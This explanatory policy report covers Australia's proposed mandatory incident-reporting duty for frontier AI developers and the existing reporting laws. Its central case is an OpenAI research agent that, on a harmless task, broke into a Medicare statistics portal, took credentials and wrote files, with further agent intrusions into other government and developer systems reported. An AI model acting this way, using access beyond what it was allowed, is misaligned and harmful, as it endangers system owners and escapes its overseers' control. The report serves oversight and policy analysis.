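# Mandatory AI incident reporting in Australia: the November 2026 proposal

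## What did Australia announce in November 2026, and is it law?

On 10 November 2026, the Australian government committed to a law that would require companies building the most advanced artificial intelligence (AI) to notify the government rapidly of incidents involving their systems. Parliament has not passed the law, so no company has that duty yet. The regulator that is meant to enforce it does not exist yet either.

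Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the duty as one of six obligations for these companies. He did so in response to an incident in June 2026, when a model belonging to OpenAI, the American developer of ChatGPT, gained unauthorised access to a data portal linked to Medicare, Australia's universal healthcare system. The incident did not come to light until September, which partly explains why the government wants rapid notification.

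Australia has no reporting duty written for the developers of advanced AI, and the November plan would fill that gap. Australia's older cyber security and privacy rules already cover some events, and the European Union and California have reporting laws written for AI. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026), a commentary for the Center for European Policy Analysis dated 30 November, is therefore a little too sweeping when it says that companies decide how, when and what to report after an AI system breaks out of its limits.

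### The basic terms

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its time. The British parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee explains in *Guardrails for growth* (2026) that frontier AI differs from conventional tools because it can serve many purposes rather than one specific task. A frontier AI company develops such models. The frontier moves as the technology improves, so a company can join or leave the group without changing what it sells.

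An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task by taking actions itself, such as browsing websites or running code. A chatbot's wrong answer is text that a person may or may not act on, but an agent that makes a mistake may already have logged in somewhere, deleted a file or sent a message. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee says that in recent incidents, agents have broken out of test environments, accessed government systems and bypassed safeguards.

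Misaligned behaviour is conduct by an AI model that its developer or user did not intend or authorise. The phrase has entered Australian official language through the Medicare case. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C) set up a review of that case on 24 September, and the review's *Terms of Reference* described a non-public OpenAI model (one not released to customers) "undertaking mis-aligned activity during an internet research task".

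Officials also refer to agentic cyber incidents, meaning cyber incidents that an AI agent causes by its own actions, whether or not a person intended them. These only partly overlap with misaligned behaviour. An agent that breaks into a hospital's records on a criminal's instructions causes an agentic cyber incident, but it is doing what its user wanted. If a model hides what it has done from testers in its developer's laboratory, that is misaligned behaviour, even though no computer system has been harmed. A law that covered only one of these categories would miss much of the other.

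The announcement did not define a "reportable incident", the legal term for an event that a company must report to an authority. In ordinary safety usage, "incident" often includes near misses, which are events that could have caused harm but did not. For example, an AI agent might try a stolen password on a government site and fail because the password has expired. Until the government writes a definition, it is unclear whether companies would have to report such an event.

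### The six obligations and the new regulator

Albanese presented the plan to reporters in Canberra. According to Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026), he said that legislation would set strong safety and security standards for all frontier AI companies operating in Australia and would create a regulator to enforce them. Neither the news agency nor White, in *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations*, an article for the privacy professionals' association IAPP, lists all six obligations. Between them they describe these:

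- independent evaluation, in which people outside the company examine its models;
- security controls at every stage of a model's development and deployment;
- assessments of risk;
- continuing disclosure of the company's safety and security framework, the document in which a developer sets out how it identifies and controls dangers;
- rapid notification of incidents to the government.

Notification reports what a model did, whereas a risk assessment or an outside evaluation covers what it might do. It therefore gives the government some means of checking whether the assessment was any good and whether the security controls held. It also depends more on the company's candour, because an evaluator can examine a model directly, but outsiders may find no trace of an event inside a company's own systems.

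The phrase "every stage" also matters because the model in the Medicare case was not on sale, so rules that began only at a product's release would not have covered it. Security controls that apply during development would cover such a model. The notification duty presumably would too, though that depends on the text of a bill.

The standards would apply to all frontier AI companies that want to operate in Australia, according to an Associated Press report that appeared as Deccan Chronicle's *Australia To Launch AI Safety Regulator After OpenAI's Breach of Government Portal* (2026). EconoTimes' *Australia Plans Six Safety Duties for Frontier AI Firms Seeking to Operate* (2026), published on the day of the announcement, reported that the government defines these companies as developers of the most technologically advanced models. This definition conveys the intention but is too vague to apply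 legally, because it contains no measure of computing power, revenue or number of users by which a company could tell whether it was covered. "Operate" could mean having an office or a data centre in the country, or merely having Australian customers. OpenAI would presumably qualify on any reading. A foreign developer with no Australian business might not, even if its agent got into an Australian system, and that developer would be the hardest to hear from without mandatory reporting.

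The planned AI safety regulator would be able to impose significant penalties on companies that fail to comply. Australia's existing AI Safety Institute studies and tests AI systems, but it cannot compel companies to hand anything over or fine those that refuse. The government announced the institute on 25 November 2025, and *Australian Government to establish AI Safety Institute*, a briefing by the law firm Bird & Bird, described it as a technical and coordination hub that would work alongside existing regulators. In a joint release of July 2026, Australian Government ministers reported that the institute had begun testing frontier systems.

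How the two bodies would divide the work is still undecided. The institute has staff who can understand a technical account of a model's misbehaviour, while the regulator would have the legal power to demand one. It seems natural for the regulator to receive reports and the institute to help interpret them, but the government would have to provide for this, because the institute's testers can't learn from reports that stay with the regulator.

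### A promise, a piece of advice and a statute

Much of the press coverage blurred the difference between announced plans and law in force. The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt 'mandatory' AI safeguards* (2026) said AI companies "will have to abide by" the new safeguards. White's headline said Australia was rolling out a regulator, although the article itself correctly described plans. Readers who saw only the headlines could easily have concluded that the duty was in force.

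Albanese made a political commitment. He said that the standards will require companies to provide mandatory notification, but "mandatory" describes the law he intends to bring to Parliament. No court could enforce the commitment, though a company would be foolish to ignore a policy statement from the head of government.

On the same day, the government released the recommendations of the review into the Medicare case, which used weaker wording than the announcement. The third of the 18 recommendations in PM&C's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI-driven cyber incident* advises the government to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting". Albanese accepted all 18, but accepting this one commits the government only to considering such reporting. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) noted that the published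 review creates no new duty and sets no reporting rule or start date. The commitment to legislate therefore rests on the Prime Minister's own announcement.

The reviewers still firmly support the aim. In their summary, they write that the government "expects and should demand major improvements in incident reporting from AI companies", and they want close cooperation with industry to be based on requirements to share detailed information promptly. The word "consider" seems to reflect officials' usual caution in leaving decisions to ministers more than doubt about whether reporting should be compulsory.

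The advice is also more specific in two ways than what Albanese told reporters. "Time-bound" implies a deadline, which "rapidly" does not. The reviewers also give misaligned behaviour and agentic cyber incidents as examples of what the reports should cover. That scope is wider than the "AI security breaches" The Straits Times wrote about, because it includes model behaviour that doesn't breach any computer system.

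Of the three, only the statute can bind anyone. Its drafters will have to define "incident" and "rapidly" clearly enough for a company's lawyers to apply them in an emergency. PM&C raised the right questions in September, when it asked the reviewers to advise on reporting obligations, thresholds, pathways and systems, meaning what companies must report, how serious an event has to be, who receives the report and how it is sent. It also mentioned that Australia is helping to develop a global approach to common standards for reporting safety incidents, which suggests that the government does not want to settle the answers entirely alone.

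### From guardrails to standards

Australia had considered somewhat similar rules in September 2024, when the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Safe and responsible AI in Australia* (2024) proposed mandatory guardrails for AI in high-risk settings. According to Gradient Institute's *Australian Government releases mandatory AI guardrails paper and voluntary AI safety standard*, the paper proposed a definition of high-risk AI, ten guardrails and several legal routes for enforcing them. The government asked for public comment on the paper and released a voluntary standard alongside it.

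Under the eighth of the ten guardrails, organisations would have shared data on adverse incidents and significant model failures with others in the AI supply chain, according to Clayton Utz's *Australian Government proposes package of AI reforms*. The information would have gone from the company that built a model to the companies that used it, whereas the 2026 plan would send it to the government. Businesses need to know about a model's faults to use it safely, but reports from every developer would let the government look for patterns across all of them.

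The guardrails never became law. White & Case's *Australian AI Update*, a briefing from another law firm, reports that the government received advice against them in 2025. The National AI Plan, which ministers released on 2 December that year, relied on Australia's existing arrangements. For major AI incidents, the plan's safety chapter, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Keep Australians safe*, pointed to existing processes, including the government's general crisis management framework. Less than a year later, the Medicare reviewers found that the government's incident-management processes were well designed for malicious cyber activity but were not built to identify or respond to a novel event of this kind. That finding appears to count against the earlier approach.

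But the change of direction came before anyone in the government knew about the Medicare incident. In *AI in Australia's interests*, a speech at the University of Sydney on 15 July 2026, Albanese (2026) set out a plan for national AI rules. The Prime Minister of Australia's media release, also titled *AI in Australia's interests*, promised a set of Australian Standards for AI. Clayton Utz's *From Principles to Power Points* reports that the government described them as clear, consistent and mandatory. A new Office of AI inside PM&C began coordinating their design that day. Its purpose is to replace rules made issue by issue and sector by sector with a single national framework.

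The July plan had other priorities. Information Age's *Govt to introduce AI data centre laws in policy pivot* led with the energy use of data centres and payment for Australian creators whose work trains AI models. The standards were to build on non-binding expectations for data centres that the government had issued in March. Lander & Rogers, a law firm, judged from the year's announcements that AI regulation was back on the legislative agenda in a more targeted form than the 2024 guardrails. The November obligations fit that description because they apply specifically to developers of the most advanced models, whereas the guardrails addressed high-risk AI in general.

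Between July and November, OpenAI made its disclosure and Parliament put pressure on the government. A bipartisan committee on AI, which Parliament had established in August, wrote to Albanese on 12 October with early advice. It wanted the government to place independent experts inside leading AI companies to report safety findings and incidents, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). Such experts could report what a company would rather not disclose. The government instead chose a notification duty, which relies on companies to report on themselves. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told the committee that the company would support a mandatory reporting framework for similar incidents.

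### When could the duty begin?

The government had not set a date for introducing the legislation when EconoTimes reported on the November announcement. The closest guide to timing is the plan for the wider Australian Standards for AI, for which the government said in July it expected to bring a bill to Parliament in early 2027. National Cabinet, where the Prime Minister meets state and territory leaders, discussed the plan in August, and the Prime Minister of Australia's communiqué, *Meeting of National Cabinet*, also mentions developing national laws by early 2027. The reporting duty and the standards are closely linked, because PM&C told the Medicare reviewers that their work would inform the standards. The duty will probably be included in the same bill or introduced soon after it.

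Later November coverage reported no change in the legal position. On 20 November, EconoTimes' *Australia Advances Planned AI Safety Regulator After Medicare Access Incident* (2026) still described the regulator as planned. The parliamentary committee then delivered its final report, with more than 40 recommendations, none of which has the force of law. According to Dynamic Business' *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI* (24 November), the committee referred to a proposed AI Safety Regulator and credited the idea to Albanese's announcement.

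The early 2027 date is for a bill, and the first incident reports would come later. Both houses of Parliament would have to pass the bill, and they might amend the terms that matter most to companies. The government would then have to set up and staff the regulator, and laws of this kind often give businesses some months to prepare before their duties start.

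## What happened at the Medicare portal, and what did the government's review find?

In June 2026, OpenAI asked an experimental model to find out how much the government spends per person on medicines for skin conditions in Victorian communities. OpenAI sets its models research questions on many subjects to make them better at finding and interpreting public information, and it expected the model to answer this one from published statistics. In a later statement, OpenAI described the model as internal only and said it lacked the full set of safeguards in the company's public products. *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026) reproduces much of that statement.

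The model was working as an agent, so it could act on websites as well as read them, and it had trouble finding the figures. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets out a timeline from documents the government tabled in Parliament in November. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare (AIHW), a federal health statistics body. Then, at around 4 or 5am on Friday 19 June, it found a way into non-public parts of the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, which belongs to Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare.

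Once inside, the agent ran commands, retrieved internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics, and wrote files to the system. It also went through source code and technical information. OpenAI says the agent was looking for the spending figures throughout. The case counts as both misaligned behaviour and an agentic cyber incident because the agent broke in without being told to, while doing a harmless task.

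OpenAI has found no evidence that the agent reached anyone's medical records. According to *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026), an article on the AI incident tracking website Bot Mutiny, Albanese called the incident "minor" in terms of personal privacy but added that similar events elsewhere might be more serious. Services Australia's security staff also investigated, but the public evidence on what the agent took comes mainly from OpenAI's review of its own records.

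### The other government systems

OpenAI named three more bodies whose websites or systems its agents had reached in June. A model used a public crime map at the New South Wales Bureau of Crime Statistics and Research to obtain configuration data, logs and website metadata. Agents also retrieved survey totals and details of the reporting system's setup from the Victorian Department of Health. OpenAI said it was unclear how much of that material the department had meant to make public. The agents failed to get past the access controls at the AIHW, and what they downloaded there appears to have been public already. The company said its agents had not accessed records of individual patients or crimes at any of the four bodies.

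The count later rose to at least five federal and state government websites, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026), published on 6 October. Four days later, Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's Jason Kwon Apologizes to Australia's AI Inquiry Over Agents' Access* (2026) mentioned a notice from OpenAI about a sixth. These totals combine quite different events. In the Medicare case, the agent ran commands on a federal server, whereas at the AIHW it may have only downloaded public figures after failing to access anything else.

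### From the breach to the Prime Minister's office

On 23 November, after a request from Senator Fatima Payman, Minister for Government Services Katy Gallagher tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about the incident. The table below combines Information Age's timeline with dates from earlier press coverage. The September dates for the notice to the Australian Signals Directorate (the country's intelligence and cyber security agency) and for Services Australia's first contact with OpenAI come from the Guardian's reporting, via Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026).

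| Date (Australian Eastern Standard Time) | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June, about 4–5am | The agent gets into the Medicare service | 0 |
| 12 August at the latest | OpenAI's security team records the incident internally | 54 |
| 10 September, 2.42am | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September, 2.12pm | Services Australia's staff find the email | 84 |
| 14 September | Staff begin checking whether the weakness is real | 87 |
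| 15 September | Staff confirm the weakness, and the agency tells the Australian Signals Directorate | 88 |
| About 19 September | The Prime Minister's office learns of the incident | 92 |
| 22 September | Services Australia first contacts OpenAI for details | 95 |
| 24 September | Albanese makes the incident public | 97 |

*OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (Pearlman, 2026) and some other accounts date the breach to 18 June, probably because it was still 18 June in the United States when the agent got in. Counting from 18 June gives 84 days between the breach and the email, the figure in Bot Mutiny, instead of 83.

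OpenAI has said that it became aware of the activity in mid-August, which is roughly consistent with the tabled date of 12 August. But the documents show only that a record existed by then. If someone at OpenAI noticed the breach earlier, the company took less than 54 days to detect it and waited more than 29 days to report it. A few days' difference matters little in a total delay of 83 days, but it would matter a good deal under a law that gave companies, say, three days to report after becoming aware.

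Nobody seems to have known about the breach for up to 54 days. OpenAI found it only because two of its models had broken into the internal systems of Hugging Face, a site where AI developers store and share code, in July. That incident led the company to review what the tabled documents describe as "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". Services Australia had not noticed the breach either. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed at the parliamentary inquiry that it might never have come to light if the company had not sent its email. A company cannot report an event it has missed, so a duty to notify would not shorten the time before discovery unless companies also had to monitor what their models are doing.

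A notification duty would most directly address the next 29 days, when OpenAI knew about the breach and Services Australia did not. The agency's staff could still confirm the weakness on 15 September, so it had apparently remained in the system throughout, where anyone else could have found it.

The government accounts for the last nine days. OpenAI emailed an address that Services Australia keeps for cyber security tip-offs from the public. Staff check the inbox once a day. They missed the email on the Thursday it arrived and found it on Friday afternoon, about 35 and a half hours after OpenAI sent it. They began checking the report in earnest after the weekend. On Monday, Garrett McDonald, the agency's chief information security officer, gave its other technology executives "an initial heads-up" about a potential vulnerability, while staff were already working to repair and harden the system.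 By Tuesday, the agency knew the vulnerability was real.

This was not especially slow for a response to a software flaw. OpenAI had described the matter as a "security vulnerability", and staff treated it as one. But OpenAI also said in the email that one of its models had found and used the weakness, a detail that would have interested a minister. Nine days passed before the news reached the Prime Minister's office, the AI Safety Institute, the National Office of Cyber Security or the National Cyber Security Coordinator, the official who coordinates the federal response to major cyber incidents. OpenAI had offered a briefing and supporting evidence in its first message, but Services Australia did not ask for details until 22 September. The Prime Minister spoke publicly about the incident two days later. The tabled messages also show that staff worried OpenAI might announce the breach before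 the government was ready to.

OpenAI informed Services Australia and the Victorian Department of Health on 10 September, the New South Wales crime statistics bureau on 18 September, and the AIHW on 24 September. OpenAI said that the activity there had not met its disclosure thresholds but that it was getting in touch to share its findings anyway, as Tilo reported in *OpenAI apologises to Australia for AI breaches* (2026).

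OpenAI set those thresholds itself. The AIHW incident was partly a near miss, because the agent tried to get past the controls and failed. According to the tabled documents, it then moved on to Medicare and succeeded. If OpenAI had been watching at the time, the failed attempt would have been its first sign that the agent would try to force its way into a government system, but the company's thresholds would not have required it to tell anyone.

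### Why OpenAI waited

When Albanese made the incident public, he said he was extremely concerned and that OpenAI had taken too long to reveal it, according to an Associated Press report published by ABC News, *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026). OpenAI apologised in a 28 September statement, *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). It admitted that its models had accessed government websites without authorisation and that it should have handled its response better.

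OpenAI said it had wanted to finish its investigation before giving each agency a detailed account, but accepted that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. Kwon told Parliament's joint committee on AI in Sydney on 6 October that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before speaking to those affected, and had learned that "it is better to inform even with partial information". He also said that OpenAI should use the right channels so that several parts of a government hear about an incident.

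The extra weeks OpenAI took before sending its first notice did not make that notice reliable. In its email of 10 September, OpenAI wrote that it had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials. Less than three weeks later, it listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved from Services Australia. The company may have been using the word in two senses, but the first notice appears to have been wrong on a point that matters a lot to a security team, because stolen credentials can let an intruder back in. Waiting may help a company avoid causing needless alarm or having to retract warnings, but in this case an early notice followed by corrections would have been no less accurate, and Services Australia could have started its repairs in August.

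OpenAI said it had added network restrictions to its research systems, expanded its monitoring and introduced controls on live internet access. It promised to tell other Australian agencies promptly and directly if it finds that its agents have affected them, share what it knows and send updates as it learns more. Kwon told the committee that the company would immediately notify those affected, monitor the training of new models more closely and extend its review of past agent activity back to November 2025.

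Information Age reported that OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations around the world about incidents involving misaligned agents, and that the company said it was spending over US$500,000 a day on that review, which uses AI models to search about 50 petabytes of data for more incidents. Kwon said OpenAI had found no incidents on Australian websites beyond those already public. The figures suggest that the Medicare breach was not a freak event, and that a regulator could expect a number of reports if the law's definition were broad.

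Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, appeared at the same hearing. Its head of safeguards, Dave Orr, said that Anthropic had looked for similar cases involving Australian government systems and found none. He said it would have told the government about one "within a matter of days or sooner" and would welcome mandatory reporting. These were statements of intent, since Anthropic had found no case to report to Australia. However, The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust* (2026) notes that Anthropic's models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations during testing.

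OpenAI also promised to set up a taskforce of outside Australian experts. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed*, reports that the group is due to propose better rules for reporting such cases before the end of the year. Its advice would arrive shortly before the government's bill. The experts may well have independent views, but OpenAI will have created the body that advises on what OpenAI should have to disclose, so the government should treat the proposals as a submission from an interested party.

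### The Rapid Review

PM&C began the Rapid Review on the day that Albanese made the incident public. Its purpose was to determine whether Australia's existing laws, governance and information-sharing arrangements were fit to prepare for a cyber incident involving AI and to respond to one. The terms of reference asked for recommendations in five areas:

- reporting requirements;
- how federal agencies share information and escalate incidents;
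- what AI firms should have to tell the government, and how they should cooperate during an incident;
- whether current offences, liabilities and penalties deter such incidents;
- how to strengthen government networks against AI.

The review's brief was much wider than finding out what had gone wrong at one agency. Only part of it concerns reporting by companies, which helps explain why just one of the 18 recommendations deals with whether to make reporting mandatory.

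PM&C worked on the review with the National Cyber Security Coordinator, the Australian Signals Directorate, the AI Safety Institute and Services Australia. The Prime Minister's November release also listed the Office of AI. All are government bodies, and Services Australia helped review events in which its own staff had played a central part. An outside inquiry might have examined the nine days more closely. Even so, the reviewers criticised the government, and their findings agree with the emails tabled later.

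The reviewers concluded that OpenAI's "initial timeliness and method of disclosure were inadequate". The method mattered too, because the same email sent to the same inbox in mid-August would have arrived four weeks sooner but might still have taken days to reach anyone outside Services Australia's technology staff. The reviewers also described the company's engagement since its first disclosure as constructive, as Albanese had in September, a day after OpenAI's apology.

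PM&C criticised the government more for failing to recognise the incident's significance than for being slow. It found that officials were unsure whether the incident was novel, or how novel it was, so the government as a whole did not consider the policy, regulatory and strategic implications early on. The emails partly support this. Services Australia's staff had a working procedure for website flaws and followed it. That procedure gave them no particular reason to consider the implications of an American company's unreleased model finding and exploiting the flaw unprompted, or to alert the people responsible for doing so.

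The reviewers wanted information to move faster between technical agencies, the agencies that support them and the National Cyber Security Coordinator. They also asked agencies responsible for other kinds of emergency to reassess their plans, because they expected AI to change the likelihood and severity of hazards well beyond cyber security. A legal deadline for companies to report incidents will achieve little if staff check the inbox for those reports only once a day, a problem Australia can fix without legislation.

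Some of the advice would apply even if every developer reported perfectly. The reviewers urged agencies to replace old technology, connect fewer systems to the internet and make more use of AI to defend those that remain connected. Kwon, whose company's agent broke in, told the committee that the Medicare breach was "not super sophisticated" and suggested that Australian organisations put more into protecting their websites. He had a point, because a criminal who used an AI agent to find the same weakness would not have told anyone about it.

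The reviewers supported reporting partly because developers can see more of their models' capabilities, behaviour and emerging risks than anyone else can. They also argued that because competition pushes developers to build more capable systems quickly, regulation should push just as hard towards safety. Besides advising on mandatory reporting, they asked the government to explore protections for people who disclose incidents, as well as possible changes to the criminal law.

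PM&C also recommended closer ties with frontier AI firms through staff exchanges and secondments, engagement with OpenAI's taskforce, and continued encouragement for such firms to set up research, training and safety work in Australia. It said the encouragement was meant to "maximise leverage" over the firms. A company with staff and investments in the country has more to lose by ignoring its regulator, but it may also have more influence over the government. OpenAI is already involved in building a large data centre on the edge of Sydney.

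The government released the recommendations on 10 November but withheld the findings, according to Bot Mutiny, which cited the Guardian's coverage. Anyone judging the new reporting duty that day had to rely on ministers' account of what had gone wrong. Their release focused on OpenAI, whose disclosure they called inadequate. By early December, PM&C had published the full text, including the criticism of the government's own processes.

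The Guardian reported that OpenAI would not face criminal penalties over the Medicare incident. When reporters asked Albanese whether the June breach would have broken the proposed laws had they been in force, he did not answer directly.

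## Which reporting duties did Australia already have, and did any bind OpenAI?

Australia already had several laws requiring organisations to report cyber incidents or data breaches, but none appears to have required OpenAI to report the Medicare breach. These laws generally place the duty on the organisation that suffers an incident. In the Medicare case that was Services Australia, although OpenAI had caused the incident.

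The main reporting duties come from three federal Acts. The Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018 (Federal Register of Legislation, 2026) deals with essential services. The Cyber Security Act 2024 deals with ransom payments, and the Department of Home Affairs explains that duty in *Mandatory ransomware and cyber extortion payment reporting*. The Privacy Act deals with personal information, and the national privacy regulator, the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC), explains how it works in *Notifiable Data Breach (NDB) scheme*.

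| Law | Who must report | What triggers the duty | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security of Critical Infrastructure Act (critical incidents) | The entity responsible for the asset | A cyber incident with a significant impact on the asset's availability | 12 hours after becoming aware | Australian Signals Directorate |
| Security of Critical Infrastructure Act (other incidents) | The entity responsible for the asset | A cyber incident with an actual or likely impact on the asset's availability, integrity, reliability or confidentiality | 72 hours after becoming aware | Australian Signals Directorate |
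| Cyber Security Act | A business in Australia with annual turnover above A$3 million, or an entity responsible for critical infrastructure | A ransom payment by the business or on its behalf | 72 hours after the payment | Australian Signals Directorate |
| Privacy Act | The agency or organisation that holds the personal information | A data breach likely to cause someone serious harm | As soon as practicable | The Information Commissioner and the people at risk |

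### Critical infrastructure

The Security of Critical Infrastructure Act comes closest to covering an intrusion like the Medicare one, because an incident can qualify without involving personal information. The Act's definition of a cyber security incident includes unauthorised access to computer data and unauthorised changes to it. Under the Department of Home Affairs' guidance for operators, *Notification of Cyber Security Incidents* (2026), adding data counts as a change, and an accident can count as an incident. In an email to Services Australia, quoted by Information Age, OpenAI admitted to both kinds of conduct, reading internal files and creating a small test file.

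If the agent had done the same thing to an electricity distributor, the distributor would probably have had 72 hours to report it. The 12-hour deadline is for critical incidents, which materially disrupt essential goods or services, and the Medicare agent does not seem to have caused such a disruption. An operator can make either report by phone, but must then provide a written record within 84 hours for a critical incident or 48 hours for any other. An operator that fails to report risks a civil penalty of 50 penalty units, the standard unit for fines in federal law. The law protects operators from damages claims over reports they make in good faith.

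The Medicare portal, however, probably fell outside the Act. Assets that belong to the federal government, or to a corporation established by federal law, are not critical infrastructure unless the government declares or prescribes them. This exclusion would also apply to the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. The law forbids the government from publishing its register of critical infrastructure, so outsiders can't rule out a declaration for the portal. But a website that publishes statistics would be a surprising choice, and the only health assets on the department's list of those with a reporting duty are hospitals.

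The Act can also treat a company that stores or processes important data for a federal agency as the operator of critical infrastructure in its own right. If Services Australia rented the portal's servers from such a company, that company might have had to report the intrusion.

OpenAI would not have had a duty to report in any of these cases. The Act applies to foreign companies, but the reporting duty falls on whoever is responsible for an asset, and the asset generally has to be in Australia. If OpenAI ran a data centre in Sydney for government customers, it might have to report an intrusion there, but the Act still wouldn't require it to report what its agent did on someone else's server.

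The Act's wording also leaves some doubt about whether it covers access by an AI agent. It defines unauthorised access as access "by a person" who is not entitled to cause it, and an AI agent is not a person in law. OpenAI is a legal person, however, and would probably be treated as having caused the access by running the agent. Under the Act, it does not matter whether anyone can identify the person responsible. A company that wanted to avoid reporting could still argue that the Act does not cover an agent's access, but Parliament could easily prevent that argument by mentioning AI systems in the new law.

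#### When would the 72 hours have started?

Even for operators that the Act covers, the deadline depends on when they become aware of an incident. Home Affairs considers an operator aware once someone responsible for spotting incidents, or able to spot them, knows or should have known about one. In one of its examples, an automated system flags something odd at 4am and staff are due to check the system at 9am. The operator becomes aware at 9am, whether or not anyone checks.

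If the Act had covered the Medicare portal, whether Services Australia reported in time could have depended on this test. OpenAI's email arrived early on Thursday 10 September in an inbox that the agency checked daily, so the 72-hour period arguably started that day, even though staff missed the message. Even if the period started only when staff found the email at 2.12pm on Friday, it ended on Monday afternoon, the day before the agency told the Australian Signals Directorate. Services Australia could have argued that it reported in time because it became aware only on Tuesday, when its staff confirmed the weakness. The department's guidance gives that argument some support, because it links awareness to confirmation when an automated system has raised an alert.

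On any of these readings, the reporting period began in September, almost three months after the breach, unless Services Australia's own monitoring should have detected the agent in June. A reporting duty on the victim can't produce a report until the victim knows about the breach.

### Personal information

Unlike the critical infrastructure rules, the Privacy Act's data breach scheme clearly applies to federal agencies, so Services Australia had to consider it. An agency must notify people if three conditions hold:

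- someone has accessed or disclosed personal information that the agency holds without authority, or the agency has lost it;
- serious harm to at least one person is more likely than not;
- the agency has not been able to remove that risk by acting quickly.

The Medicare case seems not to meet the first condition. Richard Marles, acting Prime Minister when the incident became public, told reporters that it involved aggregated medical statistics and no individual's medical data, according to Xinhua's *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026). Statistics on a whole community's spending on skin medicines are not normally information about an identifiable person.

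The agent retrieved credentials, and a list of logins might count as personal information because a username can identify an employee. If so, Services Australia would have had to ask whether serious harm to those employees was likely. Exposing a work login seems less likely to cause such harm than exposing a medical record. Anyone who assessed the breach only from OpenAI's mistaken first email would not have known to consider the credentials.

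Suppose instead that the agent had copied patients' records. Services Australia would probably have had to tell the Commissioner and the patients, because it held the records. OpenAI's position would be less clear. The scheme covers foreign companies that carry on business in Australia, which OpenAI presumably does. The OAIC considers that an organisation holds information if it possesses or controls a record containing it, so OpenAI would hold a copy once the records were in its logs. If a hacker then stole that copy and serious harm was likely, OpenAI would have to notify people, but that would be a second breach. The Act does not clearly require a company to notify people that its own agent took their records.

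Under the scheme, when two organisations hold information jointly, a breach at one counts as a breach at both. This rule would be hard to extend to an AI developer whose agent had taken a copy of the information, because the OAIC's examples are outsourcing, government contracts and joint ventures, in which the parties have agreed to share the work.

The Privacy Act's deadline for notifying is flexible, but courts do enforce it. Johnson Winter Slattery (2025), a law firm, describes a case against Australian Clinical Labs, a pathology company. The company found its customers' data on the dark web on 16 June 2022 and told the regulator on 10 July, which the court held was too late. OpenAI waited at least 29 days after recording the Medicare incident, at least five days longer than the pathology company. The comparison is imperfect because the pathology case involved a large amount of sensitive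 personal information, but it suggests OpenAI would have struggled to defend its delay if a similar rule had applied.

The federal scheme generally excludes state authorities, so the New South Wales crime statistics bureau and the Victorian Department of Health would have had to look to their own states' laws for any reporting duties.

### Ransom payments, banks and health records

The other reporting duties are narrower. Since 30 May 2025, businesses have had to report payments to criminals who lock up their systems or threaten to publish stolen data. The Department of Home Affairs says the duty applies only if a cyber incident has affected the business and it has paid the extortionist or knows that someone else has paid on its behalf.

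OpenAI could fall under the ransom rule in other circumstances. The rule can cover foreign businesses with operations in Australia and enough turnover, according to Hogan Lovells' *Australia mandates first-of-its-kind reporting of ransomware payments*. But the duty would arise if OpenAI paid someone who had attacked it, and no one demanded money in the Medicare case. Services Australia would probably have been exempt even if it had paid a ransom, because the turnover test does not apply to federal bodies, according to the law firm MinterEllison's *Mandatory ransomware payment reporting obligations in force*.

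The Australian Prudential Regulation Authority's information security standard, CPS 234, requires banks, insurers and superannuation funds to tell the authority about material security incidents. If an AI agent broke into a bank's systems, the bank might have to report to the authority as well as the Australian Signals Directorate. The standard applies only to institutions that the authority supervises, which include neither Services Australia nor OpenAI.

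Another reporting duty covers My Health Record, the national system of online patient records. OAIC's *Report a My Health Record data breach* lists who must report: the system's operator, registered healthcare providers, operators of registered repositories and portals, and registered contractors. An AI developer has this duty only if it takes on one of those roles. The event must also threaten the security or integrity of My Health Record itself, which is a separate system from the Medicare statistics portal.

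### What nobody had to report

None of these laws requires an AI developer whose agent breaks into someone else's computer system to tell the system's owner or the government. The owner may have to report the incident, but only if its system or the information in it meets the conditions of one of these laws, and only after it finds out.

In the Medicare case, none of these laws seems to have required even the owner to report. Services Australia did tell the Australian Signals Directorate, and the government's internal security policies may have required it to. Those policies do not bind private developers.

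AI companies still have some reporting duties in Australia. OpenAI would probably have to notify Australian users and the Commissioner if hackers stole those users' conversations and serious harm was likely. The law treats the company like any other business that holds personal information. Australia has no reporting duty specific to companies that develop or run an AI system that causes an incident.

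Requiring victims to report works fairly well for ransomware, because the criminals have to announce themselves to get paid. An agent looking for a statistic has no such reason to reveal itself, and its developer may have the only record of what it did. The existing laws also do not cover misaligned behaviour that stays inside a developer's own systems, because there is no outside victim to report it.

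### Voluntary channels

OpenAI could report voluntarily to the Australian Signals Directorate, which accepts reports of cyber incidents and vulnerabilities through the same web form and phone line that critical infrastructure operators use. The directorate can respond with technical help. Voluntary reports may also receive limited use protection, which restricts what the government can do with the information. This protection does not cover reports required by the critical infrastructure law.

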